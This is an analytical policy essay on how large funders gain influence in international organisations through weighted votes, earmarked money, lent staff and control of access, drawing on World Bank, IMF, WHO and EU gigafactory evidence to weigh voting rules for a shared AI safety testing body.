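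Kaja and Werker found no significant bonus for countries with board seats at IDA, the arm that lends to the poorest countries, although the same directors sit on both boards. Countries with board seats received more IDA money before 1989, but that advantage has since disappeared. Over the same period, staff ratings of each country's policies became more important in deciding how to divide the money, and a board seat doesn't seem to improve a country's rating. The ratings may not fully explain the change, because the Cold War ended at about the same time and the Bank was changing in other ways.

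This is probably the most useful precedent for small funders worried about favouritism. An AI body could publish a method for scoring risks, for example by the likelihood and severity of harm, and require staff to use it when they draft the budget. IDA's donors began to press for the ratings to include their own concerns, such as the environment, gender and military spending. The AI body's funders would presumably argue similarly about how to weigh an unlikely catastrophe against a common but smaller harm, but they would do so in the open and not separately for every project.

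Comparing countries on a board with countries off it can mislead, because a government that is good at winning seats may also be good at winning loans, or may seek a seat because it expects to need a loan. *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board* (Luongo, 2025) avoids this problem by studying two groups of African countries that take turns on the IMF's board in an order fixed well in advance. Between 1980 and 2019, a country had about four more loan conditions in a year when it was on the board.

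This increase in conditions is the opposite of what Dreher and colleagues found for Security Council members. Luongo argues that it may be a favour rather than a punishment, because a government may want extra conditions so that it can blame the IMF for reforms it already favoured. The increase was concentrated in conditions that weaken organised labour or make a programme more popular. The spending cuts and trade liberalisation that the United States has traditionally supported did not increase significantly. The argument is plausible, but it undermines much of this literature, because a simple count of conditions can't show which members are getting their way if extra conditions can be a favour. Luongo accepts that the overall increase is also consistent with powerful members coercing small ones.

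The increase was about the same whether a country's national was the director or only the alternate, which suggests that formal votes aren't the cause. Luongo thinks large members make concessions because the board prefers unanimity and a dissenting insider can embarrass them. For example, about half the board reportedly worried that a recent loan to Argentina had more to do with the Trump administration's liking for President Javier Milei than with sound policy.

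Directors can also get involved long before the board meets. At least one director took part in 10 of 19 negotiations with African borrowers who were on the board, but in only 34 of 196 with those who were not. The records don't identify the directors, so some may have come from countries other than the borrower. Even so, a small funder of an AI body might reasonably give up a few votes for a place on the committee that drafts the research programme.

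### Staff who know what Washington wants

The best evidence for anticipation comes from the World Bank. In *Pleasing the Principal*, Clark and Dolan (2021) used loans from 2005 to 2018 to study the reforms that borrowers had to complete before the Bank would release general budget support. They measured each country's distance from the United States in important UN General Assembly votes. Their model mainly compares each country with itself, so it shows what happens when a government votes closer to the United States than usual or further away.

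An increase of one standard deviation in UN voting distance went with about 5% more conditions, spread over about 10% more policy areas. The Bank was aiming for seven or eight conditions per loan in the later years, so 5% is less than half a condition. Between the two extremes of UN voting, the difference was about 30%, or roughly two conditions. Countries friendly with the United States also got softer wording, which dealt more with publishing and management and less with laws and budgets.

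Clark and Dolan then looked for signs of a bargain and found none. Loans came with no fewer conditions for Security Council members, which had votes to trade, for countries on the Bank's board, or for former colonies of whichever European country held the EU presidency. Officials they interviewed couldn't remember anyone asking to have a loan's conditions reduced, and the main finding surprised them. Clark and Dolan conclude that staff design loans the United States will like, without anyone telling them to. Some may do so deliberately because the Bank depends on the United States, its largest funder, while others may share the American outlook. Americans made up a quarter of the Bank's staff between 2006 and 2015, while Indians, the next largest group, made up 6%.

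This conclusion depends partly on ruling out other explanations. Only about 60 of the 595 observations involved Security Council members, so the analysis could have missed modestly more lenient treatment of them. When Clark and Dolan drop every observation with missing data, or allow for differences between individual years, the result for the number of conditions disappears, though the result for policy areas remains. Countries that vote with the United States may also have economic policies that the staff sincerely think need less reform.

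Expected votes can also affect what staff propose. Congress requires the American director to oppose certain kinds of World Bank loan. The United States can't block these loans alone, but Clark and Dolan cite research showing that its predictable opposition affected which loans management brought to the board. In the eleven-vote example, the six small funders could pass a project together even if the large funder voted against it. But staff who knew the large funder would oppose the project might never propose it, and the minutes would then show no disagreement.

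Other evidence suggests that staff have real independence. At four development banks, staff ratings of countries' institutions predicted lending better than measures of donors' strategic interests did. Some researchers, including Malik and Stone in their study of individual World Bank projects, did not find the usual geopolitical pattern. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith point out in *Limits of Expertise* (2026) that influence and independence can exist together. Smaller countries know that powerful members often manipulate these organisations but join anyway, and all members, including the powerful ones, still hand some authority to the staff.

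Staff who judge independently are hard to distinguish from staff who anticipate a funder's wishes, because both act without instructions. A director who gives cyber risks half the budget may be following the evidence, the large funder's wishes or both. Hiring from many countries would reduce the chance that staff share one funder's outlook, but AI testers are scarce and concentrated in a few countries.

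### A bank where China has the most votes

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in 2016, is a rough comparison because China is its largest shareholder and the United States isn't a member. During the founding talks, China reduced its vote share to reassure other governments but kept a veto, according to IGCC's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System*.

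In *AIIB*, Wang, Tang and Guo analysed 273 of the bank's approved and proposed loans from 2016 to 2024, excluding loans to China. Countries with weaker economic ties to China were more likely to get loans, and got larger ones. The evidence that the bank favoured China's political friends was more tentative. India had the largest total, $10.3 billion for 47 projects, though it is not a close political friend of China.

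Wang and colleagues interpret both patterns as Chinese influence, arguing that China uses the bank to build economic ties where it has few and to strengthen political ties where it already has them. Either could be true, but a claim of influence is difficult to disprove if both closeness and distance count as evidence for it. The study also can't separate the effect of China's votes from that of its role as founder and host.

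The AIIB may have changed the World Bank's position more than any recent shift in votes has. Developing countries that helped found the AIIB started about 22% fewer World Bank infrastructure projects a year between 2016 and 2019, although the effect weakened by the end of that period. There was no convincing sign that the World Bank was punishing them, so they probably chose to borrow less.

*Strategic Evaluations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao 2025) examines whether the World Bank tried to appease these countries by giving their finished projects better evaluations, which would be a less visible concession than more votes. An AI testing body would face a similar temptation if a member threatened to join a rival organisation, and the problem would be more serious because evaluations are its main product.

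The best test would compare lending before and after a large change in votes at the same institution, but the IMF's past reforms moved too few votes to provide much of a test. Dreher and colleagues doubt that reweighting would stop vote-trading, because it "only changes the names of the players." This may be too pessimistic, because if some countries care less than others about Security Council votes, it matters which of them can arrange the loans.

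### From loans to research

A loan benefits one identifiable country, so researchers can count who got what, and a large shareholder can use loans as rewards. But many governments can use the same published finding about an AI risk, so a large funder can't do much for a particular friendly government by choosing to study biological risks over cyber risks. The Security Council studies therefore provide relatively little evidence about how a shared AI body would divide its budget between risks.

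Small funders may also lose less from being outvoted. If the body spends $60 million on cyber risks when they wanted $20 million, they can still use the extra results, but they go without whatever else the $40 million would have bought. That could be a serious loss for a country whose main worry is how models behave in its language, because no one else might study that.

Some of the body's other decisions would resemble lending, such as whose models to test, where to put a testing centre, which companies win contracts and perhaps who sees secret results. Evaluating an ally's national champion leniently would be much like offering a loan with fewer conditions, and the ally could return the favour elsewhere. Vote-trading is probably a greater risk in these decisions than in dividing the research budget.

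Anticipation of a large funder's wishes seems likely to carry over best to an AI body. Staff would draft the research programme, and would need new money every year from a funder that paid 45% of the budget. An AI body would have one advantage over a bank, because outside scientists with access to the model can often repeat an evaluation. This gives staff a reason to be careful with their results, but does much less to stop them from avoiding a subject altogether.

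It would also be hard to prove that any of this was happening. Dreher and colleagues had 7,146 observations, one per country per year, and were looking for an effect of a few percentage points. An AI body would produce one budget a year, so after a decade its members would have only ten budgets to examine and could easily disagree about what had caused them.

The founders could make the evidence more useful by keeping better records from the start. Each funder could submit a sealed statement of how it would divide the budget, and the staff could publish their own draft before negotiations began. If the final budget moved from the draft towards the large funder's statement, votes or pressure probably caused the change. If the draft already matched the statement, the staff might have anticipated what the funder wanted or reached the same view independently. A third budget from outside scientists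 with no ties to the funders would help show which was more likely.

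## Influence through earmarked money, staff and access

Each of the more than 190 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) has one vote, however much it pays, so votes can't explain a large payer's influence there. Members meet in the World Health Assembly to approve the budget and the programme of work. Their dues, called assessed contributions, depend on each country's wealth and population. These dues cover less than 20% of the total budget, according to the WHO's funding page. The rest comes from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations, companies and other international bodies.

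Most donors earmark their voluntary contributions to the WHO, which means it must spend the money on purposes they choose. In 2022 and 2023, donors tied 87% of voluntary money tightly to particular programmes and deadlines. They gave another 6% for broad themes and let the WHO decide how to use the remaining 6.6%. The WHO fully controlled only 17% of its total funds, including dues, in those two years, and contributors almost fully controlled 76%, according to Tagesspiegel's *Global health financing*.

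### Spending and the burden of disease

*WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease* (Stuckler, King and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known attempt to measure how earmarking affects priorities. The study sorted the WHO's budget lines into infectious diseases (grouped with maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions), non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease, and injuries. It then compared the regular budget, which members decide together, with the money that donors direct.

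The last row of the table gives each group's share of the healthy years of life lost to illness, disability and early death in 2004. It comes from *Overview of research activities associated with the World Health Organization*, a survey of research the WHO supported.

| | Infectious diseases | Non-communicable diseases | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | 61% | 38% | about 1% |
| Donor-directed money | 91% | 8% | about 1% |
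| Healthy years lost | 40% | 48% | 12% |

The regular budget matches the burden of disease much more closely, though it also gives a disproportionately large share to infections and almost nothing to injuries. About a third of the WHO's spending wasn't for any particular disease, and Stuckler and colleagues assumed it was split among diseases in the same way as the rest. They report that other assumptions gave the same overall pattern.

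They treat the two budgets as evidence of what members and donors want, but members may have been responding to the donors. Donors gave $512.4 million for immunisation and vaccine development, while the regular budget provided $14.3 million. Health ministers might have spent far more on vaccines if donors hadn't already done so. The 38% for non-communicable diseases may therefore partly reflect what was left to pay for, and it doesn't show how members would have divided the whole budget.

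Disease burden is also a questionable basis for allocating funding. A disease may deserve more money than its current toll suggests because it could spread, or because a cheap vaccine is keeping the toll low. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* challenges the assumption, which it attributes to Stuckler and colleagues among others, that funding should be proportional to burden. The problem would be worse for an AI safety body because the toll of a catastrophe can't be measured before it happens.

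Later figures show a similar difference between the two kinds of money. *Trojan Multilateralism* (Sridhar and Woods, 2013) reports that in 2008–09, 25% of the regular budget went to infectious diseases and 8% to non-communicable diseases. That is a ratio of about three to one, compared with about fifteen to one for the voluntary money. The paper says the regular budget roughly matched the burden of disease, but this seems too favourable given how little went to non-communicable diseases.

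The survey of WHO activities found that 84% of the 2006–07 research budget went to the infectious group and 4% to non-communicable diseases. But it left out the WHO's cancer research agency, which would have raised the non-communicable share.

### What an earmark changes

An earmark doesn't necessarily change the total spent on its purpose, because the board can move other money away from that purpose. Suppose the seven-member AI body gives each member one vote, and the large funder again wants to spend $60 million on cyber risks while the other six want to spend $20 million. If all the money goes into a common budget, the six small funders can outvote the large one and set spending on cyber risks at $20 million.

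Now suppose the large funder earmarks $15 million of its contribution for cyber risks. The board adds $5 million and the total is still $20 million. If the large funder earmarks $40 million, the board adds nothing and the total is $40 million. In general,

$$C = \max(E, B)$$

where $C$ is total spending on cyber risks, $E$ is the earmark and $B$ is what the board's majority wants to spend in total. An earmark therefore matters only when it is larger than the amount the majority would have spent anyway.

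In practice the board can't always fully compensate for an earmark. It may have little unrestricted money, or its biologists may be unable to do the work that the earmark leaves underfunded. The WHO has both problems. *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (WHO, 2025) reports that flexible money makes up 42% of funding for the base budget, which excludes polio eradication and emergency appeals. Managers put relatively more of it into areas that donors neglect. Even so, by March 2025 the WHO had received or expected 108% of the money it needed for health coverage, which includes most programmes for specific diseases, but only 62% for health emergencies. Preparing countries for emergencies was one of the least funded goals.

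The WHO gets part of its flexible money by charging donors for the cost of supporting their earmarked programmes. It expected $662 million from these charges in 2024–25, compared with $398 million in unconditional gifts. An AI body could similarly charge 15% on a $40 million earmark, which would give its board $6 million to spend as it liked, although the donor might respond by giving less.

### Higher dues and the American exit

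WHO members have tried to reduce their dependence on earmarks. According to WHO, they agreed in 2022 to raise dues gradually from 16% of the core budget in 2020–21 to 50% by 2030–31. They have approved two of the five planned increases and are due to vote on the others in 2027, 2029 and 2031.

Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* puts dues at 40% of the $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–27. This looks high, because members had agreed to pay $1,148 million for 2024–25, and a 20% increase would bring that to about $1,378 million, or 33% of the budget. Part of the rise in the share covered by dues comes from the smaller budget. The same dues would have covered 26% of the $5.3 billion members originally planned.

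The WHO's budget shrank largely because the United States left. It announced its withdrawal on 20 January 2025, which immediately ended several voluntary funding agreements with $259 million still unspent. The WHO also stopped expecting about $260 million in dues for 2024–25. The United States had one vote in the Assembly, but a majority of members could not prevent it from leaving or force it to pay.

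Earmarking made the loss harder to absorb. In March 2025 the WHO had found 96% of its base budget, including expected gifts, but still forecast a $317 million shortfall for the salaries of existing staff. Donors had specified how most of the money should be used, so managers couldn't move it to cover the gap. They saved about $148 million by restricting travel, freezing some purchases, leaving the posts of retiring staff empty and taking other measures.

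The WHO then made much deeper cuts, going from 76 headquarters departments to 34 and losing 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, 林's (2026) article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Health Policy Watch reported from the May 2026 Assembly that the budget still had a 15% gap. Some members also didn't pay their dues in 2025, so replacing gifts with dues makes income more predictable but doesn't guarantee it.

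China now pays more in WHO dues than any other member, though its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 it promised $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that 17 months later nobody could find a record of any payment. Its dues give China no extra votes and no direct choice over spending. If it wants to choose programmes, it has the same reason to earmark money that the United States had.

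### How earmarks spread

In *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, Graham argues that states that liked the United Nations and wanted it to do more had a reason to let donors earmark their gifts, because this would bring in more money. On this account, earmarks were not simply forced on everyone else by powerful states. The UN Development Programme lifted its ban on earmarking as early as 1967, when the change probably seemed minor and technical.

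Graham (2015) argues in *Money and multilateralism* that such funding rules are part of how an organisation governs itself. A body can give all its members equal votes and still leave most decisions to individual donors, who each deal separately with the staff. Graham concludes that restricted voluntary money has made the UN increasingly bilateral in this sense. For an AI body, a clause allowing "additional voluntary contributions" might matter more than the percentages in the voting rule, although negotiators would probably spend far less time on it.

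Sridhar and Woods call the practice "Trojan multilateralism", because donors can use gifts to bring their own national aims into a multilateral organisation. They apply the term to the World Bank as well as the WHO. The Bank's trust funds for health, which hold money that donors set aside for particular purposes, grew from $95 million in 2003–04 to $2.4 billion in 2006–07, almost as much as the $2.8 billion from the Bank's core lending. Core health spending went mainly to health systems, water and sanitation, and injuries, while the trust funds concentrated on individual diseases.

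Some of that growth overstates donors' control over the Bank. Its largest trust fund belonged to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria and has its own board, so the Bank was largely holding the money on the Global Fund's behalf.

Earmarking also has advantages. The Global Fund typically paid out money nine to eleven months after committing it, much faster than a comparable education fund inside the World Bank. Donors like a narrow purpose because they can see results, and they might not give some of the money without one. If a government will pay $20 million for biological tests and nothing for a general budget, refusing the money does not make $20 million available for other risks.

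Earmarked funding can use up an organisation's general abilities without paying for them. Sridhar and Woods point out that donors benefit from expertise and monitoring that decades of core funding built. At an AI body, several donors might pay for tests of specific models while nobody pays for secure computers or research into better testing methods.

Even large donors have limited control. The WHO's staff know much more about its programmes than any one government does, the director-general appoints its expert panels, and its regional offices have considerable independence. At the Global Fund, an expert panel reports directly to the board, which makes it easier for donors to check what managers tell them. An AI body would have to choose between these arrangements, and a large funder would probably prefer the Global Fund's.

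### Lent staff, host countries and threats to leave

Members that lend staff can gain influence too. In the 1990s the UN's peacekeeping department relied on more than a hundred military officers whose own governments paid them. Most came from richer countries. Developing countries objected that they couldn't afford to lend officers on that scale and so had less say in running the department. In 1997 the General Assembly voted to phase the practice out.

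An AI body might depend on secondees even more heavily, because few people can test a frontier model for dangerous biological knowledge. If the large funder lends all of the body's specialists, it can end the testing by recalling them. The secondees may also expect their next promotion to come from the government that sent them. The body could reduce both problems by hiring its own specialists and drawing each team's secondees from several members, but it would pay more and might recruit more slowly. Refusing secondees altogether would be a mistake if it left nobody able to do the tests.

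The host country has influence apart from its votes because staff and visitors have to enter it and obey its laws. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, a visa to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva, but a secure laboratory would be harder to move. The host of an AI body could delay visas or security clearances for testers from one country, or restrict which data could leave the building.

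A member can also threaten to leave or stop paying. The United States quit UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1984 and returned 18 years later, saying the agency had reformed. The United States also withheld contributions to UN agencies while Halfdan Mahler was the WHO's director-general. People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health activists, says many people linked this to the WHO's list of essential medicines, which American drug companies opposed. Mahler called withholding contributions "financial hostage".

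Weighted voting doesn't stop such threats. The United States had the largest share of votes at the World Bank, but it also used its contributions to IDA, the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, to influence the Bank. To save a round of IDA funding in the late 1970s, the Bank promised not to lend to Vietnam. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the United States tied its contribution to the creation of an independent panel to inspect the Bank's projects. IDA provided only about a quarter of the lending by the Bank's two main arms, but the demands affected the whole Bank. A threat can also produce a change that other members may come to value, as with the inspection panel.

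Fixed costs increase the effect of a funder's threat to leave. Suppose the AI body needs $40 million of its $110 million budget for buildings, security and core staff, which leaves $70 million for projects. Project money would fall to $60 million if one small funder left, but to $20 million if the large funder left. The latter is a 71% cut, although the total budget would fall by only 45%. A reserve equal to a year of the large funder's contribution would give the others time to find money elsewhere, but building it up would take $50 million that they might reasonably prefer to spend on research.

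### Who chooses projects at two AI safety funds

Two existing funds for AI safety research mix public, corporate and philanthropic money without giving contributors weighted votes.

Britain's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under control. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the AI company Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services, which contributed computing time. The British institute leads the project and set its research agenda, with advice from a board of outside experts. OpenAI gave $7.5 million in February 2026 and said the money would fund more of the projects that had already passed review, without influencing which projects were selected.

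If that promise holds, OpenAI paid for a list that others had drawn up. It could still decide whether to fund the list, and staff who hope for another gift may keep the company's preferences in mind. The British government's influence comes more from running the fund than from its share of the money. A member of a shared AI body might similarly gain more influence by supplying the staff who write the call for proposals than by buying another vote.

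The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The four companies had formed an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, which announced that the fund would concentrate on evaluating and attacking models to find dangerous abilities. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, with an advisory committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. The Forum took over after Meridian closed in 2025.

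The companies had influence before anyone reviewed an application, because they had chosen the fund's purpose. The choice was defensible, since better tests of dangerous abilities would help nearly everyone. But a researcher who wanted to study a question such as whether a few companies were gaining too much political power would probably have needed funding from another source. Sridhar makes a similar complaint about health research, where funders' priorities largely determine which diseases get studied.

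### Access to unreleased models

If a funder withdraws its cash, another government can in principle replace the money, and several companies can supply computing time. But only the developer can supply its own unreleased model. A small funder with $10 million cannot offer a substitute, and a large one can do so only if it has a developer of its own. The body could use published models instead, but it would then learn about some dangers only after release.

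The United States has recently shown that a government can control access as well. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal and security website Lawfare in October 2026, describes the events. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

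A shared body with foreign staff might therefore need permission from the US government as well as from the developer before it could test an unreleased American model. The government would have this leverage however many votes it had, and even without a seat. It could also attach conditions to access, as donors do to money, for example by allowing tests of hacking skill but not of political bias. The body would then study hacking skill more thoroughly, even if its board had given both subjects the same budget.

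Access can also give one member a head start. A national institute that has a model for 30 days can choose its tests carefully, while a shared body that gets it for the last three days may have to repeat tests the institute has already run.

Other members have some leverage in return. Developers want to sell in their countries, and a joint requirement for testing before sale would be harder to refuse than one government's. Members could also offer something the United States lacked, such as testers fluent in many languages or results that foreign customers would trust. This leverage would probably work better on a company than on a government that regarded the model as a national security matter.

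### Earmarks under equal and weighted votes

The WHO's history only partly supports the conclusion some people draw from it, that abolishing weighted votes merely moves influence into earmarks. Voluntary money grew from 25% of its budget in 1971 to more than 75% in 2008, according to Stuckler and colleagues, but each member kept one vote throughout, so something else must have changed. One cause was a policy of not raising dues in the 1980s and 1990s, which Health Policy Watch's *WHO Needs to Explore Incentives for Flexible Donations* describes in its summary of a study by Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer. Large payers may have supported that policy because they disliked being outvoted, so the voting rule could still have contributed indirectly.

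The World Bank is a stronger counterexample because it has both weighted votes and large trust funds. Its biggest shareholders wanted control over particular programmes in addition to their votes. CERN, by contrast, has equal votes and relies mainly on mandatory contributions. Whether the founding agreement lets members attach conditions to their money seems to matter at least as much as how it distributes votes.

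Influence through earmarks also differs from influence through votes. In the example above, the large funder can use an earmark to raise spending on cyber risks from $20 million to $40 million. With weighted votes and a simple majority, it could direct the full $60 million to cyber risks if one other funder agreed. The six small funders might therefore prefer to let it earmark. An earmark would also be almost useless for blocking a decision, such as a decision to test the large funder's national champion.

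Weighted votes could also have the opposite effect and draw money into a common pot, because a government that gets votes for unrestricted money has less reason to earmark. But the growth of trust funds at the World Bank, which already has weighted voting, suggests that votes alone are a weak incentive. A common pot lets every member see and debate how the whole sum is spent, unless a large funder settles the budget with one partner in private. Earmarks can also be public if the body publishes each gift and its conditions.

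The incentive would be stronger if the founders gave votes only for unrestricted money. In the seven-member body, the large funder would have five of eleven votes if it put all $50 million into the common budget. Earmarking $20 million would leave it with three votes of nine (33%), and earmarking $40 million would leave it with one of seven (14%). The large funder would have to choose between controlling part of its own money and having more say over the common budget. The rule would not limit the influence of a funder whose main contribution was permission to test a model.

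## Voting rules enacted and proposed for shared AI projects

The international network of testing institutes started without a voting rule, and neither the Alignment Project nor the AI Safety Fund gives its contributors weighted votes. But the European Union has enacted contribution-weighted voting for large AI computing centres, called AI gigafactories. The rule covers only a few decisions, and the centres exist to supply computing power rather than to test models. Some published plans for joint AI projects would weight votes by contribution on far more decisions. One would, probably by accident, let the United States take even the most important decisions alone.

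### The EU's gigafactories

A gigafactory would have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest of the EU's current AI supercomputers. It would cost very roughly €3–5 billion, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note on the draft law. The EU runs the programme through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking, which is a legal body that lets the EU, national governments and industry fund research together. The European Commission represents the EU on EuroHPC's Governing Board, and each participating country has one representative. The board votes only if it fails to reach consensus.

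The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) gives the EU half of the board's votes, which it must cast as a block. How the countries divide the other half depends on the decision. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added the two rules for gigafactories in January 2026.

| Decision | How the countries divide their half | What it takes to pass |
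|---|---|---|
| Appointing the director, admitting members | Equally | The EU and half of the countries' votes |
| Research grants | Equally at first, then as for choosing gigafactories | The EU and 55% of the countries' votes, then the majority for choosing gigafactories |
| Gigafactory programme, choosing gigafactories, use of the EU's computing time | Among EU member states only | The EU and 55% of member states, with 65% of their population |
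| Matters concerning a gigafactory's public governance body | By money committed to that gigafactory | 75% of all votes |

Financial contributions don't affect voting power when EuroHPC's board chooses gigafactories. All 27 EU countries belong to EuroHPC, so at least 15 of them have to agree. Germany, France and Italy have almost half of the EU's population and could block a choice together, however little they paid. In ordinary EU lawmaking, at least four countries are needed to block a proposal on grounds of population, but EuroHPC's statutes don't include this condition. Norway and other participating countries outside the EU have no vote on the choice. A government that wants a gigafactory does have to promise its share of the cost before the board invites bids.

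Contributions do count in decisions about the public governance body, a committee made up of the Commission and the governments that fund a particular gigafactory. A private consortium runs the gigafactory day to day, but it needs the committee's approval to give access to foreign users who might pose a security risk, make major changes to the ownership or finances, or significantly change the strategic purpose. The contract between EuroHPC and the consortium sets the committee's working rules, so the 75% majority applies to EuroHPC's board, and the committee may use a different voting rule.

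Computing time is probably a more valuable return on a contribution than votes. The EU and each paying government get time in proportion to what they paid towards the computing equipment. EuroHPC's board sets conditions for the EU's hours, but governments seem largely free to decide how to use their own. A government could therefore study a neglected AI risk without winning a vote.

The gigafactory rules also remove the need to price chip-hours, because only committed money counts toward votes. A government gets no voting credit for donating some of its hours to the common pool. For EuroHPC's older supercomputers, countries can earn votes with in-kind contributions if an independent expert or auditor has certified their value in advance.

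### Vetoes for the EU and the largest payer

If the EU has half of the votes, the countries can't reach 75% without it, so it has a veto over the money-weighted decisions. A country that supplies more than half of the countries' money has a veto too. If its share of that money is $s$, it has $s/2$ of all the votes and everyone else has $1 - s/2$, which is less than 75% whenever $s$ is more than one half.

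All this assumes that the EU keeps its half of the votes. The 2026 paragraph on money-weighted votes mentions only how the participating countries divide theirs. It is hard to read it as replacing the EU's half, because the 2021 statutes give the EU that half as a general rule, the 2026 amendment didn't change that rule, and the paragraph immediately before it calls the countries' votes "the remaining 50 %". If it did replace the EU's half, the EU would have no vote, and a country supplying just over a quarter of the money would have a veto.

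The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more countries must at least match its payment. Suppose the equipment costs €4 billion, the EU pays the maximum of €680 million, and three countries pay another €680 million between them. The consortium would then pay the remaining €2.64 billion.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Who can pass a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
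| First split | €400 million (29.4% of votes) | €200 million (14.7%) | €80 million (5.9%) | The EU and A |
| Second split | €300 million (22.1%) | €200 million (14.7%) | €180 million (13.2%) | The EU and any two countries |

In the first split, B and C pay €280 million and have no voting power, like Luxembourg in the early European Economic Community. In the second, A pays €100 million less, C pays €100 million more, and all three countries have equal power, even though B's payment and vote share are unchanged. A government negotiating its contribution would therefore need to know what the others were paying to work out how much voting power its own contribution would give it.

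The countries can also pay more than the EU without reducing the EU's half, so the EU's votes aren't closely tied to its contribution. If the seven-member AI body copied this rule, with the large funder in the EU's place, that funder would have half of the votes and a proposal would need 75% to pass. The result would be the same as with a two-thirds threshold in the eleven-vote example, including the large funder's veto.

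Governments accepted the gigafactory rules quickly. The Commission made its proposal in July 2025, a working party met six times, and no delegation objected to the compromise text in November. This is some evidence that governments will accept money-weighted votes for shared AI equipment. But the voting rule closely follows one they had already accepted for supercomputers in 2021, and it applies to few decisions. They might have resisted more if money-weighted votes had determined where the gigafactories went.

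Irgens and Hoos, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, argue that the Commission uses the language of a "CERN for AI" for projects that fall far short of one. They want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found a single large research centre instead. Such a coalition would have to negotiate its own voting rule, which EuroHPC's members had largely done already.

### Intelsat for AGI

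Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most detailed voting rule among the proposals. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed project would build AGI rather than serve as a safety body. The paper's author expects the specifics to be "almost certainly off-base" and offers them to give others something concrete to criticise.

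Intelsat for AGI, a plan named after the satellite organisation, would allocate votes by equity in the project. The United States would hold 52%. Eight other founders (Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea) would hold 15% between them. The founders would invest in proportion to their equity. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning mainly those that don't train frontier models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but companies and individuals would get no votes.

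Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, whereas the large funder in the eleven-vote example needs a partner. The other members would have no voting power over these decisions.

The author defends the American majority as a concession needed to get the United States to join, and as a way to decide quickly. The author argues that the most likely alternative is that the United States dominates AI and its allies have no say. Intelsat's early years give the argument some support. Forethought notes that Intelsat's governing committee made most decisions unanimously even while the United States had a majority of the votes. But the United States wanted other countries' goodwill at the time, and it might care less about it if it believed that AGI was close.

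Major decisions would be harder to pass. They include which company to hire, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights (the numbers that make it work), what limits to put on the principles it follows, and how to amend the treaty. In the main text, they need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would need at least five other founders to agree. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

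The omission matters because some of the equity has no votes. Suppose companies and individuals hold $c$ of the 100 points of equity, governments hold the rest, and only voting equity counts towards the total. The United States alone then reaches two-thirds when

$$\frac{52}{100-c} \ge \frac{2}{3}, \quad \text{that is, when } c \ge 22$$

If companies bought 22 of the 23 points for sale, the United States would have 52 of the 78 voting points, enough to amend the treaty by itself. If unsold equity has no votes either, the United States could do this from the first day, when it would have 52 of 77 voting points, or 67.5%. It would keep this power until other governments had bought more than one point in total.

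The plan also leaves unclear whether a country in good standing could vote without joining. If the 10 points reserved for these countries carried no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 points for the United States to reach two-thirds of the vote.

The omission was probably a slip, since the appendix is a plain-English sketch. Restoring the founders' condition would fix it. The drafters could also measure the two-thirds majority against all 100 points, whether or not they carry votes. If members voted in whole points, the United States would then need 15 more, which would take all the other founders' points unless some other countries supported it. Intelsat's early rule, which required votes beyond those of the largest member, would also work.

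The Forethought proposal includes measures besides voting to restrain the United States. Half of the computing would be in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. These measures might restrain a government that was ready to ignore a vote, but the draft treaty includes only the division of computing.

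A small member would have more to lose here than in a testing body, because it would have promised not to train models above a certain size without the project's approval. If it lost a vote, it couldn't do the work at home instead. The author's main doubts are about slow and poor decisions, the concentration of power, and how unusual the arrangement would be.

### Companies that pay but don't vote

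Any body that takes money from companies without giving them votes could have the same problem. Suppose two of the six small funders in the eleven-vote example are companies, and the founders let only governments vote to keep companies from controlling the body. The large funder, a government, now has five of nine votes (55.6%) and can pass everything by itself.

They could keep the threshold at six of the original eleven votes and count the companies' two votes as permanent abstentions. The large funder would again need a partner, but the other four governments, with only four votes, could never outvote it. A better solution is to divide the companies' votes equally among those four governments. Each would then have 1.5 votes, for a total of six, which is enough to outvote the large funder. The large funder would object that it was paying for votes while others got them free, but it would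 keep all five votes it had paid for.

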